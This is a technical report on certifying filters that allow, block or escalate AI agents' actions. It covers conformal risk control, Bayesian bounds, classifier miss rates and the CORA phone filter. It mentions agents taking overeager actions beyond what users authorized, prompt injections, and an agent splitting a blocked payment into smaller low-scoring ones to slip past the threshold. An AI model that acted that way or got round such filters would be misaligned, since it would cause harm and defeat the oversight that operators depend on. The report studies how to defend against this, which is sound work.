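# Distribution-free and Bayesian guarantees for filters on AI agents' actions

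## What an action filter does and what a certificate for it claims

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as paying invoices, sending emails and running commands on a computer. Whenever the agent proposes an action, an action filter lets it run, blocks it or sends it to a person.

People used to review agents' actions themselves, and they did it badly. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and with so many prompts they stop reading what they approve. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor swapped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session, and only 143 of 1,053 testers refused it. Automatic filters have since taken over much of this work, which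 raises the question of how much harm they let through.

A certificate for a filter is a mathematical bound on harm that holds under stated premises. Distribution-free methods set the filter using a record of past actions with known outcomes. They assume nothing about the shape of the probability distribution behind the record, but they do assume something about how past and future cases relate. Bayesian methods start with a range of possible explanations of the data, weigh each by the evidence, and bound the harm of an action using the explanations that remain plausible. Both approaches can give a bound of "at most 1% harm", but the bound means something different in each.

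### From a score to a decision

Most filters that people have tried to certify have two parts, a detector and a threshold τ. The detector gives each proposed action a risk score *s*, where higher means more likely harmful, and the filter lets the action run if *s* < τ. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this type for agents that operate a phone's screen. The agent looks at a screenshot and proposes a tap, a swipe or some text to type. A separately trained model scores that action against the user's original goal. If the score is too high, the action goes to another model, which recommends dropping it, asking the user, or having the agent reconsider.

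Claude Code's auto mode skips the classifier for read-only actions and for edits to files inside the project. For every other action, a fast check gives a single yes or no, and a slower check that writes out its reasoning reviews whatever the fast one flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The calibration methods below adjust a threshold, so they would first need such a classifier to produce a graded score instead of a yes or no.

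Blocking an action can itself cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle, where refusing to act causes the crash. Its definition of a safety filter, borrowed from control theory, therefore includes a fallback policy that replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. Delaying an invoice payment by a day does little harm, so it is reasonable to count a blocked payment as harmless. The certificates in this report mostly assume that blocking is harmless, and that assumption would need checking for any agent whose inaction can hurt someone.

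### The payment agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. An accountant has given each of 999 past payments that the agent proposed a harm label ℓ, which is 1 if making the payment would do harm (a duplicate invoice, a fraudster's bank account) and 0 if not. These payments are the calibration set. The company must keep them separate from the detector's training data, because a detector tends to score cases it was trained on more accurately than new ones. The company will accept a harm budget α of 1%.

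What the budget limits is the average of a loss,

$$L(\tau) = \ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s < \tau\},$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 only when a payment is harmful and the filter lets it run. Raising the threshold can add harm but never remove it, a fact on which the calibration methods depend.

The average includes all proposed payments, even the blocked ones. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, the filter lets 400 run, and 8 of those are harmful. The average loss is 0.8%, which is within the budget, but the selective risk, meaning the rate of harm among payments that ran, is 2%. The two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues bound the average loss, but they explain a 1% budget as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which describes the selective risk.

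### Exchangeability

Old payments are a guide to new ones only if the two are related in some way. Distribution-free methods define this relation precisely as exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls cases *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ exchangeable if, for every reordering σ, the list (*Z*σ(1), …, *Z*σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as the original list. You then can't infer anything about the order of the values from knowing which values occurred.

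The property holds, for example, if the company takes 1,000 payments from one month, shuffles them, has the accountant label 999 and gives the last one to the filter. The last payment's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores (ties aside), whatever the payments look like and however bad the detector is.

Now suppose the 999 payments date from spring and the filter goes live in December, after fraudsters have started sending invoices in the name of a new supplier. The harmful payments cluster late in the list, so exchangeability fails because a payment's position helps predict whether it is harmful.

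Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose fraud is high in some years and low in others, and the company does not know which kind of year it is in. A harmful payment is then evidence of a high-fraud year, which makes the next payment more likely to be harmful, so the payments are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because reordering the payments within either kind of year does not change their joint probability, and a mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable.

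Agents can strain the exchangeability assumption even when conditions stay the same. After a filter stops an action, the agent tries something related, so successive actions in a task depend on each other and on their order. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and split their calibration data into blocks of consecutive steps to reduce the dependence. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an agent's whole run as the unit. It separates runs that needed intervention from those that did not, and assumes that runs are exchangeable within each class. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, but the assumption still rules out systematic differences between past and future runs of the same class.

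### Prior and posterior

The Bayesian approach begins with theories. A theory *h* is one complete probabilistic explanation of the data, and it also predicts harm. Before looking at the data, the company gives each theory a prior probability. Afterwards it multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data *D*, and rescales so that the results add up to one. That is the posterior:

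$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h).$$

A company might have two theories about payments to suppliers who changed their bank details in the past week. Under the low-risk theory, 1% are harmful; under the fraud theory, a fraud ring is at work and 20% are. The company initially gives the low-risk theory a 90% probability and the fraud theory 10%. Its records contain 20 such payments, one of which was harmful. The probability of that record is about 0.0083 (0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) under the low-risk theory and 0.0029 (0.2 × 0.8¹⁹) under the fraud theory, so the fraud theory's probability falls from 10% to 3.7%. The fraud theory still matters because it predicts much more harm. Weighting the two predictions by their posterior probabilities gives the next such payment a 1.7% chance of being harmful, which is over the risk budget even though the favoured theory puts it at exactly 1%.

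### Five meanings of "at most 1% harm"

Write τ̂ for a threshold computed from the calibration set *D*, and *L*ₙ₊₁ for the loss on the next payment. The weakest of the usual claims concerns an average over everything:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)] \le \alpha.$$

If many companies each drew 999 random calibration payments, set their own threshold and let the filter handle one new random payment, on average at most 1% of them would make a harmful payment. This is a marginal guarantee, the kind that conformal risk control provides. It averages over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains for the parallel case of prediction sets. A real company, though, calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold.

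That company may prefer a statement about the filter it actually has:

$$P_D\big(\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau) \mid D] \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The inner expectation averages over new payments with the threshold fixed, and the outer probability is only over the draw of the calibration set. With a failure probability δ of 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets produce a filter whose true harm rate is within budget, but the company never learns for certain whether its own set is one of them. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang) uses this form for coding and web-browsing agents.

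A filter that meets its target on average can still exceed it on many individual calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, the error rate of a conformal prediction set follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets. The same calculation applies to the payment filter if harmful payments are common enough for the budget to bind. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the true harm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points and exceeds 1% for roughly 46% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the company has to aim for a lower average. It also has to assume that the cases are drawn independently, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores settle near their true distribution.

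Adaptive conformal inference supports a claim of a quite different character:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\tau_t) \le \alpha + \frac{C}{T} \quad \text{for every } T \text{ and every sequence of payments}.$$

Nothing in the bound is random. The threshold τₜ moves after each outcome, and *C* is a constant that depends on the size of those moves. The bound doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if a fraudster picks the payments one by one. However, it limits only the long-run average of harmful payments, not their timing. A hundred harmful payments in ten thousand meet a 1% target whether they are spread over a year or all occur in one afternoon.

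An operator also wants to look at the filter while it runs, and perhaps switch it off. Repeated looking spoils an ordinary 95% statement. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, are all correct only 36% of the time. An anytime-valid certificate puts all the moments inside a single probability:

$$P(R_t \le \alpha \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where *R*ₜ is the true harm rate under the threshold in force at time *t*. The whole stream of payments and outcomes is random. The usual tool is Ville's inequality. It concerns a nonnegative running quantity that, given its past, is never expected to grow. If such a quantity starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor that Chen and colleagues designed puts a related statistic to work inside a single run, multiplying up evidence of trouble and intervening once the product passes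 a preset level.

Then there is the payment on the desk right now, to a supplier with new bank details:

$$P(\ell_{n+1} = 1 \mid x_{n+1}, D) \le \alpha.$$

The data *D* and the proposed action *x*ₙ₊₁ are fixed. Only the outcome and which theory is true are uncertain, and the probability is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. In the example above, this probability was 1.7%, so a filter that enforces this claim would hold the payment. A filter with only a marginal guarantee might allow it and offset its risk with safer payments.

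Distribution-free methods cannot provide a useful version of this last claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when cases vary continuously, a procedure that guarantees coverage for every individual case under every distribution is no more informative than one that ignores the data. Bayesian bounds avoid this limit through the extra assumption that the prior gives enough weight to a theory that is true or nearly true.

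### Why a benchmark score is not a certificate

Developers publish error rates for filters in use. For auto mode's full pipeline, Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The miss rate is 17% on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30% from sampling error alone.

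The rate at which harm gets through is the miss rate multiplied by the share of proposed actions that are harmful. That share depends on the deployment, so even an exact miss rate doesn't determine how much harm gets through. With a 17% miss rate, the payment company stays within its 1% budget if 2% of proposed payments are harmful (0.34% get through) and exceeds it if 10% are (1.7%).

The miss rate itself also moves with the test set. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The results differ wildly from Anthropic's own:

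| Dangerous actions tested | Let through | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Harmful actions under ambiguous requests | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Red-team attacks, after the developers hardened the filter | 7% | Anthropic |

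Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and do not see a contradiction. Part of the gap comes from the classifier's design, because it never examines edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the state-changing actions in their test. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. Anthropic itself warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

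*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's counterpart for its Codex agent approves 99.1% of the real requests that reach it, and denies 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and 99.3% of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads). The paper adds that it, too, should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

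Some harm is out of a detector's reach altogether. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that one and the same command, `make clean && make`, deletes disposable build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. A detector that sees only the command text must give both the same score, and no threshold can separate them. In their tests, auto mode left harm in 14.8% of tasks on one benchmark and 62.7% on another, where the danger lay hidden inside the tools that the commands invoked. (They ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figures bear on the design more than on the deployed product.)

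A certificate's marginal guarantee holds for any detector, however poor, provided the threshold was calibrated on exchangeable labelled data. With a poor detector, the filter stays within the budget by blocking nearly everything. A better detector lets more useful work through at the same level of harm, and calibration ties that level to a number the operator chose.

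## Setting the filter's threshold with conformal risk control

To choose a threshold, the company can try one out on its 999 labelled payments and count the harmful ones that would have run. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that turns this count into a guarantee. Take the largest τ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

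Here *L*ᵢ(τ) is the loss on calibration payment *i*, so the sum counts the harmful payments that the filter would have let through. The rule adds 1, the worst-case loss on the next payment, because that payment's label is not yet known.

With *n* = 999 and a budget of 1%, the count plus one must be at most 10, so at most 9 harmful calibration payments may pass. If 40 of the 999 payments are harmful and the tenth-lowest score among those 40 is 0.31, the threshold is 0.31. Nine harmful payments score below the threshold and run. The tenth scores exactly 0.31, so it does not run. The accountant can save work by labelling payments from the lowest score upwards and stopping at the tenth harmful one, since no payment with a higher score affects the threshold.

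If the whole set contains nine or fewer harmful payments, every threshold passes the test and the filter lets everything run. A stream with so few harmful payments stays within the 1% budget on average without any filter, though this may surprise an operator who expected some filtering.

The threshold that the rule selects, τ̂, satisfies the marginal guarantee that the expected loss on the next payment is at most α. For yes/no losses, the rule is a form of split conformal prediction, a standard method for building sets of plausible answers. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had already described that case. The 2022 paper extends it to graded losses, such as the amount of money lost.

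### Why the rule works

The awkward part of the proof is that τ̂ depends on the first 999 payments but not on the thousandth. Once the company has set the threshold, the new payment is no longer interchangeable with the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues get around this with a second threshold, which nobody could compute in practice because it uses the new payment's label as well. Call it τ′, the largest τ for which the average loss over all *n* + 1 payments is within budget:

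$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\tau') \le \alpha.$$

The usable threshold τ̂ is never higher than τ′. The rule for τ̂ charges a full 1 for the new payment, and the payment's real loss is at most 1, so any τ that passes the first test also passes the second. Lowering a threshold can only remove harm, which gives

$$L_{n+1}(\hat\tau) \le L_{n+1}(\tau').$$

We still need to bound the right-hand side. Suppose we know the collection of 1,000 payments but not their order. This fixes τ′, which doesn't depend on the order. By exchangeability, each payment is equally likely to be the new one, which came last. The expected loss on the new payment is therefore the average loss over all 1,000, which is at most α by the definition of τ′. In our example, τ′ lets at most 10 harmful payments through, so the chance that the new payment is one of them is at most 10 in 1,000. The bound holds for every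 possible collection of payments, so it also holds on average over collections, which completes the proof.

The rule uses nearly all of the budget. In the example, the expected harm is exactly 1% if no two scores tie and harmful payments are common enough for the budget to constrain the threshold. For graded losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most 2/(*n* + 1) below the budget when the losses are independent and have no common jumps.

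They also tested the rule on four tasks with graded losses. In one, a model marked tumour pixels in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of tumour it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Random splitting makes the images exchangeable, so the experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether exchangeability holds in real use.

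### What the loss must look like

The proof relies on an upper limit on the next payment's loss. If the company measured losses in euros and no payment could lose more than *B* euros, the extra 1 in the rule would become *B*. If *B* were 50,000 and there were 999 calibration payments, that term would add €50 to the average, so the company could not certify an average loss below €50 per payment.

Without a maximum loss, no amount of data can guarantee a limit on the average loss, because a sample can miss rare, enormous losses. Bates and colleagues show that a confidence bound on the average that is valid for every non-negative loss with a finite mean must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. If one payment in a million loses a trillion euros, the average loss is a million euros per payment, but a sample of 999 payments will almost certainly include no such loss. A company can set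 its own maximum by sending every payment above some amount to a person.

The loss must also never fall as the threshold rises. Otherwise, the rule may choose a setting that did well on the calibration cases only by chance. Suppose a filter has 100,000 possible settings, and each causes harm in a random half of cases, independently of the others. With 19 calibration cases and a 10% budget, the rule accepts any setting with at most one harmful case. A given setting has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of passing, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 100,000 will pass. The company then deploys that setting and sees harm in half of its cases. A similar counterexample in the 2022 paper brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

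Tightening a threshold on a fixed list of actions can't cause this problem, because it only removes actions, but it can when the agent reacts to being blocked. If the filter stops a large payment and the agent splits it into five small ones with lower scores, the stricter threshold has added harm over the whole task. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by assigning each case its worst loss at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. This gives a useful threshold only when the loss is nearly monotone to begin with. For an agent, the company would also need to know what the agent would have done under each threshold.

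Actions run only if *s* < τ, and not if *s* ≤ τ, because scores can tie. Suppose a crude detector gives 50 harmful payments the same score of 0.3 and no harmful payment a lower score. Under the strict rule, the threshold is 0.3 and none of the 50 run. Under the *s* ≤ τ rule, every threshold below 0.3 is acceptable, so the upper limit of the acceptable thresholds is 0.3. But at exactly 0.3 all 50 payments run, and the harm rate is about 5% instead of 1%. The proof fails under this rule because the average loss may not be within budget at τ′ itself.

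The phone filter CORA, described below, uses the non-strict form. It avoids the problem in practice by considering only thresholds that occur as scores in the calibration set, so the chosen threshold meets the budget. CORA's short proof applies exchangeability directly to τ̂ without going through τ′, which leaves a gap. The conclusion still holds because the 2022 theorem covers it.

### From an average to 95% confidence

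With the limit of 9, nearly half of calibration sets produce a filter that exceeds the budget, so a company that wants to be confident in its own filter has to let fewer harmful payments through.

Bates and colleagues start with one fixed threshold. If the calibration payments are independent draws, the number *K* of harmful ones that pass has a binomial distribution. With a true harm rate of exactly 1%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer among 999 is 2.9%, and the chance of seeing 5 or fewer is 6.7%. So 4 is convincing evidence at the 95% level and 5 is not. More generally, the upper confidence bound on the harm rate at τ is

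$$\hat R^{+}(\tau) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le K(\tau)) \ge \delta\},$$

which is the highest harm rate that would still produce so small a count with probability at least δ. If 9 harmful payments pass, this bound is about 1.6%. If 4 pass, it is about 0.9%.

The company then selects the loosest threshold for which the bound is below α there and at every stricter threshold. Each bound is 95% reliable only for a threshold fixed in advance, but the probability of selecting a threshold that is too loose is at most δ, however many thresholds the company examines. This is because the true harm rate never falls as the threshold loosens. Let τ* be the threshold at which the true harm rate is exactly α (assuming the rate varies continuously). Any threshold that is too loose lies above τ*, so the company can select it only if the bound at τ* is also below α. That bound would then be below the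 true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

Requiring more confidence means blocking more payments. The table gives the limits for 999 calibration payments and a 1% budget, and the average true harm rate of the resulting filters if the limit binds.

| Guarantee | Harmful calibration payments allowed | Average true harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 9 | 1.0% |
| With 90% confidence | 5 | 0.6% |
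| With 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% |
| With 99% confidence | 2 | 0.3% |

The choice of bound matters a lot at such small budgets. Hoeffding's inequality, the textbook bound for averages, adds a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed harm rate. For 999 payments and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so Hoeffding's inequality could not certify a 1% budget even if no harmful payment passed. Bates and colleagues include it only as an illustration. They recommend the exact binomial bound for yes/no losses and, for graded losses, a bound that tightens when the losses vary little.

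### Searching over more than one setting

A filter may have several settings, such as a score threshold and a maximum payment size, and its harm rate may both rise and fall as a setting increases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by turning calibration into a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the hypothesis is that its true harm rate exceeds α. The p-value is the chance that this few harmful actions, or fewer, would pass if the true rate were exactly α. A low p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. In the payment example, a setting that lets 4 harmful payments through has a p-value of 0.029.

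Testing many settings at the 5% level (δ = 0.05) would certify some unsafe ones by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the probability of at least one such mistake as 1 − (1 − δ)^*N* for *N* unsafe settings with independent tests, which is 99.4% for a hundred settings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings, which makes each test much stricter. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005, and with 999 payments, only a threshold that lets no harmful payment through can have a p-value that low.

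Fixed-sequence testing lets the company test many settings without making each test stricter. Before looking at the calibration data, the company writes down an order in which to test the settings, for instance from the strictest threshold to the loosest. It tests each at the full 5% level, certifies those that pass, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. So the chance of certifying anything unsafe is also at most 5%, and the payment filter's limit stays at 4 harmful payments however many thresholds are on the list.

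The guarantee doesn't require the harm rate to be monotone. Testing the settings in a poor order still gives a valid certificate, but a setting may fail early and leave the company with an overly strict filter. If no good order is obvious, the company can use part of its data to choose a promising sequence of settings and the rest to test them. It can also start at several points in the list, provided it divides δ among them.

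The certificate covers all the settings that passed simultaneously, so the company can choose among them however it likes. For example, it can use the same calibration data to pick the setting that lets the most payments run. It can also add a second limit, such as blocking at most 10% of legitimate payments. Each setting then has two p-values, one for each limit, and must pass the test using the larger one.

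*Learn then Test* tested the procedure on an image classifier that had to keep two error rates within their limits with 90% confidence. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one variant broke a limit 10% of the time, the full 10% that δ allowed. δ is therefore better read as a realistic failure rate than as a cautious overestimate. The method can also certify harm per executed action, which may rise or fall as the threshold changes.

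### The smallest budget a company can certify

Even if no harmful calibration action passes the filter, the rule for the average guarantee requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. A 0.1% budget therefore needs at least 999 calibration payments, and no harmful one can pass. With fewer payments, the rule blocks everything. A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ instead requires (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ, which takes roughly three times as many payments at 95% confidence.

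| Harm budget | Payments needed for the average guarantee | Payments needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A filter built on these minimums is fragile because, when the limit is zero, the single lowest-scoring harmful payment sets the threshold. If the detector gives one fraudulent invoice a very low score, or the accountant mislabels one good payment as harmful, the filter may have to block nearly everything. For harms that an operator would accept only once in a million actions, the company would need about a million calibration cases, which rules out this kind of certificate for most rare disasters.

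Grouping calibration cases into batches raises the smallest risk budget that the method can certify. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide whether a language model's answer goes to the user, is withheld or goes to a more careful process. It divides the cases into batches and averages the losses within each batch using random weights. This gave a more stable threshold than the ordinary rule, but the extra term in the batched rule is 1/(*G* + 1), where *G* is the number of batches. With a thousand cases in 20 batches, the rule can't certify any budget below about 4.8%.

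### CORA and its results

*From Debate to Decision*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, calibrates a fairly simple decision, whether a group of language models should act on its answer after debating a multiple-choice question. The system averages the models' stated probabilities and forms a conformal set of plausible answers. It acts only if the set contains exactly one answer, and otherwise hands the question on. With a 5% limit on how often the set omits the right answer, the system withheld action in 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer. It can act on a wrong answer only when the set omits the right one, so the 5% limit also applies to autonomous mistakes.

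CORA, which Feng and colleagues released in April 2026, applies the same mathematics to actions on a phone. Its risk-scoring model, the guardian, is a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small added layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 1,588 labelled steps, about half of them harmful, and gave harmful steps three times the weight. The guardian treats text on the screen as evidence and never as an instruction, so a pop-up can't change the goal. A model called the diagnostician reviews blocked actions.

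Calibration uses the rule at the start of this section, on tasks separate from the training data. In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, the rule selected a threshold of 0.952. The agent ran 89.95% of the steps, and the harmful steps that ran made up 2.42% of all steps. Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 let through less harm (0.56% to 1.86%) but blocked somewhat more steps.

Harm is far below the 5% budget, although it should be close to 5% when the budget binds and the data are exchangeable. Either many harmful steps share nearly the same high score, so a slightly looser threshold would have let in a large group of them at once, or the calibration steps were more dangerous than the held-out ones.

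In a separate test of the diagnostician, with the same threshold and number of steps, harmful actions ran in 5.67% of steps, which is over the 5% budget. The share of steps that ran also rose, from 89.95% to 93.30%. If the two tests used the same steps, as their matching totals suggest, then 36 more actions ran after the diagnostician reviewed the blocked ones, and 35 of those were harmful. With a simple rule-based reviewer, harmful actions ran in 8.84% of steps. The theorem limits harm among actions that pass the threshold, but it does not cover actions that a later reviewer releases unless the calibration losses include the reviewer's decisions.

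Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm. One half, Harm-150, has 150 tasks in 29 apps, divided equally among harmful requests, malicious instructions on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. The other half has 150 harmless tasks. The table shows results on Harm-150 for AutoGLM, an agent that operates Android phones, with and without various safeguards. Each figure is a share of all steps, following the paper's formulas.

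| Agent | Harmful steps that ran | Steps that ran | Steps sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, unfiltered | 3.58% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| With a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% | 3.85% |
| With keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% | 46.15% |
| With a second model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
| With CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

CORA's harm rate, the quantity that conformal risk control limits, was 4.37%, slightly worse than the unfiltered agent's 3.58%. CORA also sent 19.23% of steps to the diagnostician for review. The paper calls this the over-intervention rate, although it includes steps that were right to review. On the harmless tasks, the rate was only 0.42%.

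In CORA's favour, more steps ran with the filter than without it (79.80% against 44.44%), and harm per executed step was lower (5.34% against 6.42%). But a filter can only remove actions the agent proposes, so the two runs can't have involved the same proposals, and the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's own formulas. Harm per executed step can't be lower than harm per step, yet the paper reports 22.59% per executed step and 24.37% per step for the keyword rules.

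Including the harmless half of the benchmark lowers CORA's harm rate to 2.19% and the unfiltered agent's to 1.79%. The harmless tasks double the number of cases in the average without making either agent safer. An operator could meet a budget the same way by giving an agent more routine work.

The guardian's sensitivity also leads it to flag many safe cases. On another benchmark, a public test of phone agents called MobileRisk, CORA caught 76.47% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 53.92% of the safe ones. A second model acting as critic caught only 28.57% of the unsafe cases and flagged 9.76% of the safe ones. On 20 everyday tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the agent completed 8 with CORA and 6 without it, too small a difference to settle whether the filter helps or hinders ordinary work. CORA added little delay, with steps averaging 21.37 seconds compared with 20.52 without it.

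The Phone-Harm results do not test the certificate. People wrote the benchmark's tasks independently of the calibration data, and Feng and colleagues describe it as an external test distribution. Its steps are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration steps, so the theorem does not apply to them. The harm rate of 4.37% is encouraging because it is below the 5% budget of their other tests, but it comes from one new set of tasks, and a rate of 8% would not have contradicted the theorem. They also describe a version of the rule that weights calibration data by app, but do not claim that it fully restores the guarantee.

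## What an average harm budget leaves unprotected

When its assumptions hold, conformal risk control limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful but still run. An operator may care more about the share of completed payments that were fraudulent, or the share of whole tasks that ended badly. A 1% budget can leave both rates far above 1%.

### Harm among the actions that run

The selective risk is the average loss divided by the share of actions that run. If the filter lets 20% of payments run, a 1% budget permits harm in 5% of those that run.

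A filter with a poor detector can meet its average harm budget without making the payments it allows any safer. Suppose 5% of proposed payments are harmful and the detector's scores are pure noise. To keep the average loss at 1%, the calibrated filter lets about 20% of payments run. Because the scores are unrelated to harm, 5% of those payments are harmful, the same rate as without a filter.

The noise detector shows why Feng and colleagues can't promise at most 1% harm among autonomous actions "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality". Their theorem supports that promise only if every action runs. The difference was small in CORA's held-out test, where harm occurred in 2.42% of all steps, or 2.69% of executed ones. On the harmful half of Phone-Harm, counting only executed steps raises the harm rate from below 5% to above it.

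In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend limiting the average loss when the operator can tolerate a fixed total of harm, and the selective risk when every case that goes ahead should be low-risk. They point out that a system can keep its average loss within the limit while letting through a few rather dangerous cases.

The company can't put the selective risk directly into the calibration rule, because it can fall as well as rise when the threshold loosens. Suppose the lowest-scoring payment is harmful, the next 99 are harmless and the nine after that are harmful. As the threshold rises to admit each group, the selective risk goes from 100% to 1% and then up to 9.2%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes the same behaviour in systems that answer only when confident, where accepting another correct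 answer lowers the error rate and accepting a wrong one raises it.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, starts by rewriting the target as an ordinary average. In the notation of the payment filter, the new loss is

$$\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s < \tau\} + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \ge \tau\}.$$

A harmful payment that runs costs 1, a harmless one that runs costs nothing, and a blocked payment costs α. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The loss still isn't monotone, so the guarantee needs an allowance for instability. Let *K* be the largest number of places in the score ranking by which the threshold moves when one case drops out of the data. For budgets below one half, the average loss exceeds α by at most

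$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

Bounding the selective risk requires dividing the excess by the share of actions that run. With 999 calibration payments, a 1% budget, an average *K* of 1 and 20% of payments running, the excess after division is about 1 percentage point, so the selective risk is at most about 2%. The corollary as printed leaves out the division, so it is correct only if every action runs. The company can estimate the average of *K* by resampling its data. *K* tends to be small when the detector ranks payments well, and large when the error rate stays close to α over a long range of thresholds.

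*Learn then Test*, described in the previous section, can certify the selective risk with 95% confidence, but only executed payments count as evidence. Certifying a 1% limit requires at least 299 executed payments, none of them harmful. If a fifth of proposed payments are executed, that means labelling about 1,500 proposals.

Bai and Jin use e-values instead. From the calibration data they compute a non-negative number *E* for each new case, built so that the expected product of *E* and the case's unknown loss is at most 1. Suppose the company reviews *m* payments together and runs *k* of them only if each has an *E* of at least *m*/(α*k*). Then 1/*k* is at most α*E*/*m* for every payment that runs, and so

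$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\ \text{runs}} L_j \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j E_j.$$

The right-hand side has an expected value of at most α. This guarantee suits a company that approves invoices in a nightly batch. If an agent waits for a decision after each proposal, each batch contains one proposal (*m* = 1), and the guarantee reduces to the ordinary marginal guarantee because a batch in which nothing runs counts as zero harm.

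A filter can also achieve a low selective risk by allowing almost no actions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore aims to jointly certify the selective risk and the share of accepted cases.

### Rare fields and rare actions

A payment call has several fields, such as an account number, an amount and a note to the recipient. Text in an incoming email may properly influence the note, but if it changes the account number, the money can go to a thief. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts fields into roles, including targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content. It calls a field violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

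Suppose a filter keeps violations to a share α of all fields, and role *r* makes up a share *p*ᵣ of those fields. In the worst case, every violation falls in that role, and its violation rate is α/*p*ᵣ. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data, so a 1% overall budget permits violations in up to about 8% of targets.

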